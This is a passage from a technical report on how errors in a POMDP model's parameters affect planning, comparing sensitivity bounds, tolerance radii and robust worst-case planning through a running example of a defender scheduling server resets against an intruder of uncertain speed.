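In *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions* (2009), Ross, Izadi and colleagues proved such a result. They wanted guarantees that would make POMDPs acceptable in medicine and other critical applications, where the model's parameters come from limited data or expert judgement.

Their proof works with conditional plans. A conditional plan is a complete tree of instructions: wait now; if the detector sounds, reset; if it stays silent, wait again; and so on for $t$ steps. Take any such plan and compute its expected discounted cost from state $s$ twice, once with the true model, giving $v_t(s)$, and once with the assumed model, giving $\hat v_t(s)$. Write $P(s',o\mid s,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid s',a)$ for the joint probability of the next state and signal, and $\hat P$ for the same quantity in the assumed model. If both models have the same costs, the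 first action costs the same in both, and the difference comes entirely from what follows:

$$v_t(s)-\hat v_t(s)=\gamma\sum_{s',o}P\,(v_{t-1}-\hat v_{t-1})+\gamma\sum_{s',o}(P-\hat P)\,\hat v_{t-1}$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the gap one step later, so it can't exceed the largest such gap. The second depends on how much the models disagree about a single step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest value, over all states and actions, of $\sum|P-\hat P|$, which mathematicians call the L1 distance. Let $R$ be the largest cost of a single step. No plan can then cost more than $R/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the second sum is at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. If $g_t$ is the largest gap for any $t$-step plan,

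$$g_t\le\gamma\,g_{t-1}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad g\le\frac{\gamma R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for plans of any length. This $g$ limits the prediction error. Regret takes one more step. The chosen plan really costs at most $g$ more than the planner expected. The planner expected it to cost no more than the truly best plan, whose cost it also had wrong by at most $g$. Therefore

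$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

The proof also covers a planner that uses the wrong model to track the intruder as well as to plan, even though no belief appears in the proof. The planner's later beliefs depend only on its starting belief, its model, and the actions and signals so far. Its starting belief and model therefore determine the action it will take after every possible sequence of signals. These actions form a conditional plan that already reflects the wrong belief updates, and the proof evaluates that plan in the true model. The starting belief must be right, as it is for a defender who has just reset.

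The bound is pessimistic partly because of its factor of 2, which allows for the chosen policy turning out worse than expected while the best policy turns out better. Usually a faster intruder makes both worse. When the speed rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the running example, the hourly cost rises by 1.099 for the 8-hour schedule and by 0.375 for the 2-hour schedule. The proof adds these two gaps to get 1.474, but they partly cancel, and the actual regret is 0.467. The proof also gives a tighter limit on prediction error than on regret, though in the CSLE test the prediction error was large and the regret apparently small.

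*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) gives the same kind of guarantee for planning against an opponent. It models the opponent as an agent that sees everything and reasons a limited number of levels ahead. The planner computes the opponent's likely actions in advance and includes them in its own transition probabilities, much as a defender does with an attacker. The performance lost is at most proportional to the error in predicting the opponent, though this bound is of little use to the defender if the constant is very large.

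### The grid test

Ross and colleagues tested their bounds on a standard problem in which an agent searches a grid of 16 cells for a goal, and the other 15 cells look alike. The agent earns 1 each time it reaches the goal, then restarts in a random cell. They added noise to the moves so that the agent sometimes jumped to a cell farther from the goal or, in another version, nearer to it, and averaged the results over 250 runs of 1,000 steps. This resembles getting the speed wrong, since the noise makes progress slower or faster. The error grew roughly linearly with the noise, as the theory predicts.

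For a noise level of 0.2, Ross and colleagues list an observed error of 1.12 and three bounds on it. The general bound is 24.96. The bound is 15.6 for additive noise, where each probability is off by at most 0.2, and 1.56 for multiplicative noise, where each is off by at most 20 percent of its value. The multiplicative bound is close to the observed error, but it fails when checked.

The paper does not state the discount factor, but all three bounds require $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2=3.9$, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.61. With that discount factor, an agent earning the maximum reward of 1 at every step would collect about 2.5 in total. The undisturbed policy's reported reward is 3.73, which needs a discount factor of at least 0.73, so the bounds and the runs can't have used the same discount factor. The figure of 24.96 also implies an L1 distance of 3.2, but the L1 distance between two probability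 distributions is never more than 2.

The bound of 1.56 also assumes multiplicative noise, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. Moves in this grid are certain, apart from the random jump after the goal, so any noise that sends the agent somewhere new makes an impossible move possible, and the multiplicative bound doesn't apply. Shifting 0.2 of the probability to another cell gives an L1 distance of 0.4. The correct bound is then 3.12 with a discount factor of 0.61, and at least 8 with any discount factor that allows a reward of 3.73. A bound of 8 is too loose to be informative about a loss of 3.73. The runs still show a linear pattern, but the test doesn't show that the bound is tight.

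### The bound in the running example

For the intruder, the L1 distance is easy to compute. From the door, the true model gives probabilities of 0.80 for staying and 0.20 for advancing, and the assumed model gives 0.95 and 0.05. The differences add up to 0.30. The detector is the same in both models, so it adds nothing. With $R=20$ and $\gamma=0.95$,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\times0.95\times20}{0.05^2}\times0.30=4{,}560$$

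A defender who lost 20 every hour would have a total discounted cost of 400, so the bound is more than ten times the worst possible outcome. The actual difference in discounted cost between the 8-hour schedule and the best fixed schedule is between 8 and 9.

Ross and colleagues describe their bound as much tighter than the trivial limit $R/(1-\gamma)$, but that holds only when $2\gamma\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$. For these two speeds, the discount factor must be below 0.625, which suits a defender who gives little weight to outcomes three hours away.

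Better data would not make the bound useful either. For the bound to guarantee a regret of at most 1, the loss from a single reset, the defender would have to know $q$ to within about 0.00003. If the true value is near 0.05, estimating it that precisely with 95 percent confidence would take records of about 170 million hours of intruder activity.

Weaker theoretical results give only the direction of an error, not its size, but they are often more useful. If one detector's signals are a blurred copy of another's, the best achievable cost is at least as high with the blurred detector. Similar orderings exist for transition models, under conditions much like those for threshold policies. If the faster model always leads to more advanced beliefs and costs rise with the stage, the best achievable cost is higher under the faster model. A defender who suspects that his speed estimate is too low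 can then conclude, without solving a second model, that his cost forecast is also too low.

### Wrong policy, wrong beliefs, or both

The bound above treats the planner as a whole, while Demirci and colleagues separate the loss caused by a wrong policy from the loss caused by wrong tracking. In policy transfer, tracking still uses the true model, so only the wrong policy causes loss. Under full misspecification, which is the defender's situation, both losses arise.

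Their analysis starts with a model's distribution over tomorrow's beliefs, given today's belief and action. Their first theorem bounds the distance between two models' distributions by twice the sum of two L1 distances, one between the transition models and one between the observation models. The bound holds for any two models and any starting belief. For the two attacker speeds, it is 0.6, and the distance can never be more than 1.

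That takes care of a single step. To get from there to costs, Demirci and colleagues prove an inequality that splits the regret in two. In this report's notation,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta+2M\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[e_t]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the two models' distributions over the next belief, and $M$ measures how steeply the best achievable cost changes as the belief changes. The quantity $e_t$ is the distance between the correct belief and the planner's belief at time $t$. It depends on how much probability the planner assigns to the wrong states and how far away those states are.

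The first term is the model error, which remains even if tracking is perfect. The second is the belief error, discounted and summed over time. It is zero under policy transfer with the right starting belief, but under full misspecification it is nonzero and its size depends on whether tracking errors fade or accumulate.

### When tracking errors fade

Two forces act on the planner's belief error. Each update with the wrong model adds some new error, at most $\epsilon$ on average. The same update also stretches or shrinks the error already there, by a factor of at most $\kappa$. Demirci and colleagues show that

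$$\mathbb E[e_{t+1}]\le\kappa\,\mathbb E[e_t]+\epsilon$$

If $\kappa$ is below 1, the effect of old errors shrinks toward zero and the long-run total error is at most $\epsilon/(1-\kappa)$. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the inequality does not bound the long-run error.

The running example with the detector off shows both effects. At the true speed of 0.20, the correct update multiplies the probability that the intruder is still at the door by 0.8 each hour. If a planner knows the true speed but starts with a probability that he has left that is wrong by 50 percentage points, its error shrinks by a fifth each hour, to 40 points after one hour, 16 after five and 5 after ten.

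If a planner starts with the right belief but assumes a speed of 0.05, its error grows at first instead. It is 15 points wrong after an hour, 45 after five and 50 after nine. The error shrinks later only because even this planner eventually assigns a high probability to the intruder having moved, and by then he has probably had the asset for a while. In the inequality, $\kappa$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.15, so the error can be at most 75 points. The actual peak of 50 is not far below that, so the theory describes tracking error quite well here.

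What makes errors fade is mixing: intruders in different stages become hard to tell apart because they tend to end up in the same place. Demirci and colleagues measure this by overlap. Let $\delta_T$ be the smallest share of probability that the next-state distributions from any two states have in common, under the least favourable action, and let $\delta_O$ be the same for the signals. One sufficient condition for fading is that

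$$\kappa=(1-\delta_T)(3-2\delta_O)$$

is less than 1.

The running example fails this test with all three stages and the detector on. While the defender waits, an intruder at the door and one at the asset can't be in the same stage an hour later, so $\delta_T$ is zero. The signals from those two stages overlap by half. That makes $\kappa$ equal to 2, and the guarantee does not apply because it requires $\gamma\kappa$ to be below 1.

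The formula is conservative in two ways that matter for intrusion. First, a more informative detector makes $\kappa$ larger, because the formula has to allow for a single signal driving two beliefs apart, as the alert in hour 4 of the earlier example did. Second, the formula leaves out the effect of averaging over alerts and silences. In that example, updating on the detector's output slightly narrowed the gap between the planners on average.

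It also leaves out the benefit of resets, because it uses the least favourable action. In practice a reset causes complete forgetting, since the intruder is then known to be at stage 0 whatever the planner believed before. The running example forces a reset at least every 12 hours. A defender who rebuilds his servers on a schedule therefore limits how long a wrong speed can corrupt his tracking, even if none of the theorems apply. The optical equipment that recovered by itself had a weaker form of this protection.

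At the opposite extreme, the state never changes and the detector's signals carry no information. Demirci and colleagues use this case as their example of failure. Here $\kappa$ is exactly 1 and beliefs never change, so a wrong starting belief is never corrected. An intruder who stays on one machine and triggers no more alerts than an ordinary user comes close to this.

For a defender whose detector is right and whose starting belief is right, the final bound under full misspecification is

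$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta+\frac{2\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\kappa)}\,\epsilon$$

The second term accounts for the loss from assuming the wrong speed when tracking the attacker. Demirci and colleagues point out that it is of the same order as the first, so a misspecified planner has the same kind of guarantee as one that tracks perfectly, but with a larger constant. This matters because errors in the belief could in principle have been far worse than errors in the policy.

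The formula gives the defender no better a limit than the older bound does. Its conditions hold, for example, when the intruder has only one step to make, there is no detector, and every hour he is inside costs 20. At the two speeds used throughout, the formula then gives a limit of about 11,500. A sharper variant, which also requires errors to fade over time under the assumed model, gives about 5,300, and the method of Ross and colleagues gives 4,560. All three limits are far above the total cost, which can't be much more than 400.

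The newer bounds are better suited to problems where states are a measurable distance apart, unlike the three stages of an attack. L1 distance treats a robot misplaced by a centimetre the same as one misplaced by a kilometre. If nearby positions produce similar sensor readings, Demirci and colleagues can instead measure the transition error by how far the probability has moved, so a centimetre counts as a small error.

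### Starting from the loss

Both bounds start from an error in the model and limit the loss it could cause. It is usually more productive to start from the loss. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a fixed policy and the largest loss its owner will accept, then look for the largest error in the observation model that keeps the loss within that limit, called the tolerance radius. They argue that designers often can't say in advance how wrong their models are, and that many policies in use come from rules of thumb or rough approximations. Even these policies have a tolerance, and someone should know it before deployment.

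Let $\delta$ be the most by which any signal's probability may differ from the assumed one. A larger $\delta$ allows every model that a smaller one does, so the worst case never improves as $\delta$ grows. Bisection can therefore find the boundary between safe and unsafe values. Each step tests the value halfway between one known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, then keeps the half that contains the boundary.

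The difficult part is finding the worst case for each trial value, which depends on the kind of error the designer expects. A badly calibrated sensor has the same error every time the system is in a given state. Kraske and colleagues call this the sticky case. In the non-sticky case, the error may vary with the history, as if an opponent chose it afresh at every step. This gives the opponent more freedom, so the tolerance is never larger than in the sticky case, but it is much easier to compute. For a finite-state controller, they prove that the opponent can do equally well by knowing the controller's current node instead of the whole history. The computing time then grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their non-sticky method handled a case with 1.5 million combined states in about half an hour, while the sticky version ran out of memory on a much smaller one.

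The error a policy can tolerate is often about the same whether or not the error can vary. For a small rover deciding whether to cross a patch of sand, with a 10 percent loss allowed, the policy tolerates an error of 0.1006 if the error can vary and 0.1078 if it can't. A designer can therefore usually compute the figure for a varying error, which is easier, and treat it as a slightly cautious answer for a fixed one.

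The tolerance varies enormously from one problem to another. Kraske and colleagues computed it, with errors free to vary, for near-optimal policies in three standard problems: listening for a tiger behind one of two doors, deciding when to feed a crying baby, and sending a rover to sample rocks.

| Problem | Largest error for a 5% loss | Largest error for a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
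| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |
| Rock sampling | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |

Within each problem, allowing five times the loss allows roughly five times the error, as the theory predicts. But the rover policy can tolerate an error about 45 times as large as the tiger policy can. A single worst-case constant for all POMDPs has to cover problems like the tiger, so it is very pessimistic for the others. It makes more sense to compute the constant for one's own policy.

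A tolerance can also separate policies with similar expected performance. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one written for a machine that is 99 percent accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90 percent accurate. Each lets through about 1 bad part in 100 when used with the machine it was written for, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates far more measurement error.

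### A tolerance for attacker speed

Kraske and colleagues treat errors in the signals, not in the transitions, but the same idea applies to errors in the attacker's speed. Suppose the defender resets every 8 hours and will accept a cost of up to 0.5 an hour. The cost is 0.268 at the assumed speed of 0.05 and 1.367 at 0.20, so it reaches 0.5 at some speed in between. We can find that speed by repeatedly halving the interval. The cost is 0.784 at 0.125, 0.501 at 0.0875 and 0.376 at 0.069, and a few more steps put the boundary at about 0.087.

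For a finite-state controller, the analyst would solve the linear equations for the controller's cost at each trial speed instead of using the formula for clock resets. The analyst would also have to search the whole range of speeds for the highest cost. A faster intruder can set off alerts sooner, so the highest speed is not always the worst for a policy that responds to alerts.

When the defender acts on a fixed schedule, it never helps the defender if the intruder moves faster in some hour. The certificate therefore covers varying speeds as well as constant ones. The expected cost stays at or below 0.5 as long as the intruder's chance of advancing never exceeds 0.087 in any hour, even if he varies his speed at will and knows the schedule.

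The same calculation for other intervals shows what a defender would pay for more tolerance:

| Reset every | Hourly cost at $q=0.05$ | Highest speed for a cost of 0.5 | Highest speed for a cost of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.000 | none | any |
| 2 hours | 0.525 | none | 0.224 |
| 3 hours | 0.382 | 0.094 | 0.196 |
| 4 hours | 0.320 | 0.098 | 0.179 |
| 5 hours | 0.290 | 0.096 | 0.169 |
| 8 hours | 0.268 | 0.087 | 0.152 |
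| 12 hours | 0.281 | 0.080 | 0.148 |

With the stricter limit, the choice of interval hardly matters. Resetting every 4 hours raises the tolerated speed only from 0.087 to 0.098, and no fixed interval raises it further, because above that speed even the best schedule has a loss of more than 0.5. With the looser limit, moving from 8 hours to 3 raises the tolerated speed from 0.152 to 0.196 but adds 0.114 an hour to the loss at the assumed speed. A defender who picks his schedule from the last column is close to planning for the worst credible speed rather than on his best estimate.

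A limit on cost is also different from a limit on regret. At a speed of 0.087, the 8-hour schedule has a cost of 0.5 an hour, while the best fixed schedule would have a cost of about 0.453. Most of the increase comes from facing a faster intruder and would have happened even with a perfect estimate. The cost limit is the right one for checking whether the policy's cost is acceptable. To find out whether a better estimate would help, the defender should bisect on regret, which means solving for the best policy at each trial speed.

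Once he knows the tolerance, the defender still has to decide whether an intruder could plausibly be 1.75 times as fast as he assumes. Modest evidence can help him decide. If six completed steps on record took an average of 20 hours each, a 95 percent upper confidence limit for $q$ is just under 0.087, provided that speeds are constant and the next intruder is no faster than those six steps suggest.

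## Position two: plan for the worst credible speed

The second school starts from a range of credible speeds for the intruder and chooses the policy whose worst result over that range is best. Planning on a best estimate treats the intruder's speed as unknown but unaffected by what the defender does, even though the intruder chooses his own tools and working hours. If he finds out how often the defender rebuilds the servers, he can choose the pace that does the most damage. The average speed of past intrusions is a poor guide to his speed because he is free to depart from it.

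The case gets stronger as the possible loss grows. Suppose losing the asset in the running example costs 200 instead of 20. The best schedule is then a reset every 2 hours against the slow intruder ($q=0.05$) and every hour against the fast one ($q=0.20$). Mistaking a slow intruder for a fast one adds 0.25 an hour to the defender's costs, and the opposite mistake adds 3.50. With a loss of 20, the two mistakes add 0.257 and 0.467. When one breach costs more than hundreds of needless resets, a defender needs to be very sure that the intruder is slow before planning on it.

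A range is also easier to justify than a single number. Anyone who assumes a speed of 0.05 has to explain why it isn't 0.04 or 0.07, whereas a range of 0.05 to 0.20 only requires an argument that speeds outside it aren't credible. If the true speed is in the range, the real expected cost can't exceed the forecast. With this range, a worst-case planner resets every 2 hours and forecasts a cost of 0.900 an hour, while a defender who assumed 0.05 could incur about five times his forecast.

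### A game against nature

A robust POMDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of models. Write $J(\pi,T)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ when model $T$ generates events. The robust policy solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{T\in\mathcal U}\ J(\pi,T)$$

The planner takes the maximum over models, but within each model it still averages over chance outcomes. For example, that average includes cases where an intruder with $q=0.20$ may need 20 hours to get through the door.

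Game theorists read this formula as a contest between the defender and "nature", their name for whatever sets the probabilities. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, worked out the rules of that contest for hidden states. In one common version, an hour of the running example goes like this:

1. The defender looks at the alerts so far and decides to wait or reset.
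2. Nature picks a speed from the range.
3. The intruder advances with that probability, and the detector sounds or stays silent.
4. The defender incurs the cost of the hour, and nature gains the same amount.

Bovy and colleagues prove that games of limited length have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. A defender who can randomise therefore loses nothing if the attacker knows his strategy.

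### Whether the speed may change, and what the attacker sees

These rules don't specify whether nature picks a speed every hour or once at the start. Bovy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probability from one moment to the next. An automated script is like the dented blade, and a human intruder who sprints and pauses is like the wind. In intermediate cases, nature can postpone a choice but has to stick to it afterwards, like an intruder who picks a tool when he first meets a certain kind of server.

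If the defender can see the state, the two versions often give the same value. They do so when the cost is discounted or the horizon is finite, and the uncertainty is separate for each state and action. An optimal defender then does the same thing whenever he faces the same situation, so the most damaging speed there is the same on every visit, and being able to change it gives nature no advantage. Bovy and colleagues prove that this equality fails under partial observability. A defender who can't see the stage acts on his memory of past alerts, so he may respond differently on two visits to the same stage, and the most damaging speed may differ too. The sticky and non-sticky errors that Kraske and colleagues studied are the same two cases, and for their rover the gap was small. But published solvers differ in which version they assume, often without stating it, so two solvers can return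 different policies for the same range of speeds.

The worst case also depends on what nature, here the attacker, can observe. He knows which machine he holds, but he may not see the defender's alerts or know the defender's next action when he chooses his pace. Extra information can only help him, so a planner who is unsure what he sees can assume that he sees everything and accept a more cautious policy.

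The belief update becomes harder to interpret because each constant speed gives a different valid update, so a range of speeds produces a range of beliefs. After three quiet hours and an alert, the probability that the intruder has moved is 33 percent if he is slow and 76 percent if he is fast. Those limits still hold if he can change speed every hour, because a faster hour only raises the odds that he has moved. A rule to reset at 50 percent doesn't settle whether to reset, because the threshold falls between those limits. If the speed is fixed, the planner can track it along with the intruder's stage as part of the hidden state, but this requires a prior over speeds. If the speed can change at will, Bayes' rule gives a single belief only after the planner assumes a particular rule for how the speed changes.

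### One speed, or a different one for every state

For visible states, the robust version of the planning equation is

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains the credible next-state probabilities for one state and action. The planner finds the worst probabilities for that state and action alone, then moves on to the next pair. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains, this adds one small optimisation to each step of the standard method, and the optimisation is easy when the set is convex. For a range of speeds, the planner only has to compare the two ends.

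The shortcut requires a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the transition probabilities for one state and action can vary independently of those for any other. A weaker form, which requires independence between states but not between actions, also allows a step-by-step solution. Without either assumption, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, so an efficient method for all convex sets is unlikely to exist.

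A single unknown speed does not form a rectangular set. If the intruder moves at 0.20 at the door, he also moves at 0.20 inside. A rectangular planner ignores that link and allows one speed at the door and another inside. For a defender who resets by the clock, this does not change the worst case, because the worst choice is 0.20 everywhere, which is a single speed.

The loss appears when an intruder benefits from speed at one stage and slowness at another. Suppose he has to break in during the first hour, then spend a second hour copying files without touching a decoy machine. A faster intruder touches more machines, so let $q$ be both his chance of breaking in and his chance of hitting the decoy. He succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$. If $q$ can be anything from 0.05 to 0.80, his best value is 0.50, and he succeeds 25 percent of the time. The rectangular version lets $q$ differ between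 the two hours, so he can break in with $q = 0.80$ and copy with $q = 0.05$, which succeeds 76 percent of the time. The defender would then plan for an intruder three times as successful as any who keeps the same $q$ in both hours. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, state the general rule that removing the links between stages enlarges the set of models, so the worst case can't get better.

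Partial observability makes worst-case planning even more pessimistic. When a planner evaluates a finite-state controller one node and one hidden state at a time, it allows the worst-case speed to differ between nodes, as if the attacker could read the defender's memory and adjust his speed to it. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* that this evaluation gives a conservative bound on the controller's performance.

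Some researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that keep part of the link between states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds every transition from a small number of shared, uncertain factors and still gets a form of robust value iteration. This suits a hidden cause that drives many states towards the same destinations, but not attacker speed, because moving one step further leads to a different place from each stage.

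When only the speed is unknown, however, a defender can test a finished policy without assuming rectangularity, by searching the range of speeds as before for the one at which the policy performs worst. Finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is still difficult when the speed must stay fixed.

### How planners compute a robust policy

The oldest method extends value iteration to beliefs. Galesloot and colleagues trace robust POMDPs to a 2015 paper by Osogami, whose algorithm adds nature's choice to the standard equation:

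$$V(b)=\min_a\max_{T\in\mathcal U}\Big[\sum_s c(s,a)\,b(s)+\gamma\sum_o P_T(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^T_{a,o})\Big]$$

Nature's model $T$ determines both the probability of each signal and the planner's belief after receiving it. The planner therefore tracks the intruder as if the worst case were happening, even when it isn't.

Keith (2019), in *Operational Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found this effect in the tiger problem, where listening reduces the reward. Keith planned an ordinary policy for exact probabilities and a robust one for probabilities that could be off by up to 0.2. When the assumed probabilities were correct, the robust policy identified the right door 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary one. But it earned much less reward because it kept listening when it no longer needed the information.

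Value iteration over beliefs is practical only for small problems, so later methods search for a finite-state controller. Suilen and colleagues did this in 2020 with quadratic programming, and Cubuktepe and colleagues in 2021 with sequential convex programming, which replaces a hard optimisation problem with a series of easier approximations. Both methods require the user to fix the number of memory nodes in advance.

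Galesloot and colleagues use a neural network to find the memory structure. Their method starts with any model in the uncertainty set and computes a good policy for it with a fast approximate solver. It then trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to imitate that policy. The method groups similar internal states of the network to turn it into a finite-state controller, whose worst-case performance it can compute exactly. It then uses a linear program to find a single fixed model on which this controller does especially badly. The method retrains the network on that model, repeats the cycle and keeps the best controller found.

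They tested it on four problems with up to about 13,000 states. In the first, a pilot avoids another aircraft, and the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the other aircraft turns each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The median worst-case cost over 20 training runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the sequential convex method with three memory nodes and 116.6 with nine. No policy could do better than 94.2, the cost for a pilot who sees everything.

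The other three problems are closer to the case of an unknown speed. They take place on grids with adversaries, and the chance that a move covers several squares instead of one lies between 0.1 and 0.4. In Evade, the two methods were almost level at 37.6 and 38.0, and some policies trained without accounting for the uncertainty did at least as well. In Avoid, training on the upper end of the range alone did slightly better than the full method, while training on the lower end did very badly. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the upper end happened to be close to the worst case. In Intercept, where the agent has to gather information, the convex method with three nodes did best. The fast solver that supervises the network assumes the agent will see the full state after one step, so it undervalues gathering information. An intrusion planner built on it might have the same weakness.

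Another group of methods searches forward from the current situation instead of computing a complete policy. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that samples possible next states and gives extra weight to the bad ones. On two test problems with wrong transition probabilities, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than the ordinary version. The computation grows exponentially with the length of the search. Massas and Indelman reduce it by pruning actions that are provably worse than others. Both planners need to see the true state, so neither can yet run on alerts alone.

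#### A short list of speeds

The defender can avoid rectangular sets by listing a few complete models and letting nature choose one permanently. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for cases such as disagreement among experts about how a system works. It adds the identity of the true model to the hidden state, so each hidden state in the running example becomes a stage and a speed. A reset returns the intruder to stage 0 but leaves his speed unchanged.

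The result is an ordinary POMDP, except that the prior over speeds is unspecified. The solver therefore looks for the policy that does best against the most damaging prior, using a standard POMDP search for the policy and linear programming for the prior. Because the speed can't change, later alerts give the defender information about it, which the policy can use. A rectangular planner loses this advantage because it lets the attacker move slowly for ten hours and fast in the eleventh.

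Bovy and colleagues warn that the models must measure rewards on the same scale. If one expert uses much larger numbers than the others, the robust policy may fit that expert's model and do poorly on the rest. The same could happen to a defender who lists a ransomware gang and a bored student as possible attackers, and puts the gang's damage at a thousand times the student's.

#### What no algorithm can do

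Two 2026 papers establish how hard these problems are by proving that rectangular robust POMDPs, in which the speed may change at every step, are equivalent to games where both players may have incomplete information. In the construction, nature moves after each state and action by choosing a corner of the uncertainty set. For a range of speeds from 0.05 to 0.20, the corners are the two endpoints. Nature can produce any speed in between by choosing randomly between them each hour. For example, choosing 0.20 with probability one fifth and 0.05 otherwise gives a speed of 0.08.

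In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) consider goals such as keeping an intruder away from the asset forever. If both sides see everything, an algorithm can decide whether the defender can guarantee this, and its running time is proportional to the size of the model. If the defender has only partial information, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Whether a defender with partial information can keep the chance of success above a given level, such as 99 percent, is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

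When the objective is a cost, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) finds that an algorithm can always decide whether a target is achievable over a fixed number of steps, though probably not quickly. For a long-run average, such as cost per hour, the question is undecidable. For discounted costs, a planner can approximate the best value as closely as it likes. Most of this difficulty is already present in ordinary, non-robust POMDPs, which include undecidable problems. The running example is much easier because a forced reset at least every 12 hours divides it into short games.

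### What each criterion chooses

Without a detector, the example has few enough schedules to compare by hand. The following table uses speeds from 0.05 to 0.20 and shows which interval each criterion selects.

| Criterion | Reset every | Hourly cost, $q=0.05$ | Hourly cost, $q=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at the best estimate, 0.05 | 8 hours | 0.268 | 1.367 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 2 hours | 0.525 | 0.900 |
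| Lowest worst-case regret | 3 hours | 0.382 | 1.027 |
| Lowest worst-case relative regret | 4 hours | 0.320 | 1.154 |

The worst-case cost depends only on the fast intruder, so minimising it gives the best schedule against him and ignores the cost if the intruder is slow. Regret takes both into account. Resetting every 3 hours has a regret of 0.114 against the slow intruder and 0.127 against the fast one, and every other interval has a regret above 0.25 against one of them. Relative regret favours a longer interval because it divides by the best possible cost, which is small against the slow intruder.

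#### When the fastest intruder is the worst

To plan robustly, a defender who resets on a fixed schedule only needs to solve the ordinary planning problem for the fastest credible attacker. This also works for a defender who responds to alerts, but only if moving faster doesn't make the attacker trigger many more alerts.

Suppose the intruder is inside, the defender resets at any alert, and $a$ is the hourly chance of an alert while the intruder stays at that stage. The odds that he reaches the asset before an alert stops him are

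$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,a}$$

With the same detector for both intruders ($a=0.3$), the slow one reaches the asset 15 percent of the time and the fast one 45 percent. The fast intruder would be less likely to reach the asset only if his value of $a$ were more than 4.75 times as high. For example, if the slow intruder sets off an alert in 12 percent of hours, the fast one would have to do so in more than 57 percent. Even then he might cause larger losses per hour, because he also gets inside sooner. The fastest intruder is therefore the worst case unless he is also much noisier, as in the decoy example, where an intruder with $q=0.80$ succeeds 16 percent of the time and one with $q=0.50$ succeeds 25 percent.

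### The charge of over-caution

Critics object that the defender must reset often, every day, to guard against an attacker who may never come. Resetting every 2 hours instead of every 8 nearly doubles the cost if the attacker is slow. The 2-hour schedule is better than a 3-hour one only if the chance of a fast attacker is above 53 percent. A worst-case planner therefore acts as if a fast attacker were more likely than a slow one, whatever the evidence.

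The defender still has to guess, but now about the highest credible speed instead of the likely one, and records of past intrusions usually provide less evidence about extremes than about averages. Lowering the bottom of the range has no effect, but raising the top from 0.20 to anything above 0.224 makes hourly resets the best schedule, at a cost of 1.000 an hour whatever the intruder's speed.

Keith measured how much robust planning lowers reward on the tiger and crying baby problems. The table shows average rewards (higher is better) over 500 simulations with probabilities that could be off by up to 0.2.

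| Problem | Ordinary policy, probabilities as assumed | Robust policy, probabilities as assumed | Ordinary policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 20.3 | −0.4 | −77.2 | −13.4 |
| Crying baby | −18.4 | −25.2 | −69.0 | −66.2 |

In the tiger problem, robust planning loses about 21 when it isn't needed and gains about 64 when it is. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be worthwhile when the chance of the worst case exceeded 24 percent. In the crying baby problem, it loses 7 and gains 3, so that chance would have to exceed 71 percent. Whether worst-case planning is over-cautious therefore depends on the problem, and a defender can find out by running the same four simulations for their own network.

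Supporters have three replies. One is to use a smaller range of speeds. The six completed steps in the earlier example put the speed's upper limit at just under 0.087. With that as the top of the range, the worst-case schedule is a reset every 4 hours, which costs 0.320 an hour against the slow intruder instead of 0.525.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Many robust planners, including the one by Shazman and colleagues, allow every model within a certain distance of the estimate. To include a speed of 0.20, a set centred on 0.05 has to allow any shift of 0.15 in the transition probabilities. That includes a 0.15 chance that the intruder goes from the door to the asset in a single hour, which no speed in the example allows. Even a defender who reset every hour would then lose the asset 15 percent of the time and incur a cost of 4.0 an hour. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this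 by keeping impossible transitions at probability zero and giving each of the others a range of probabilities.

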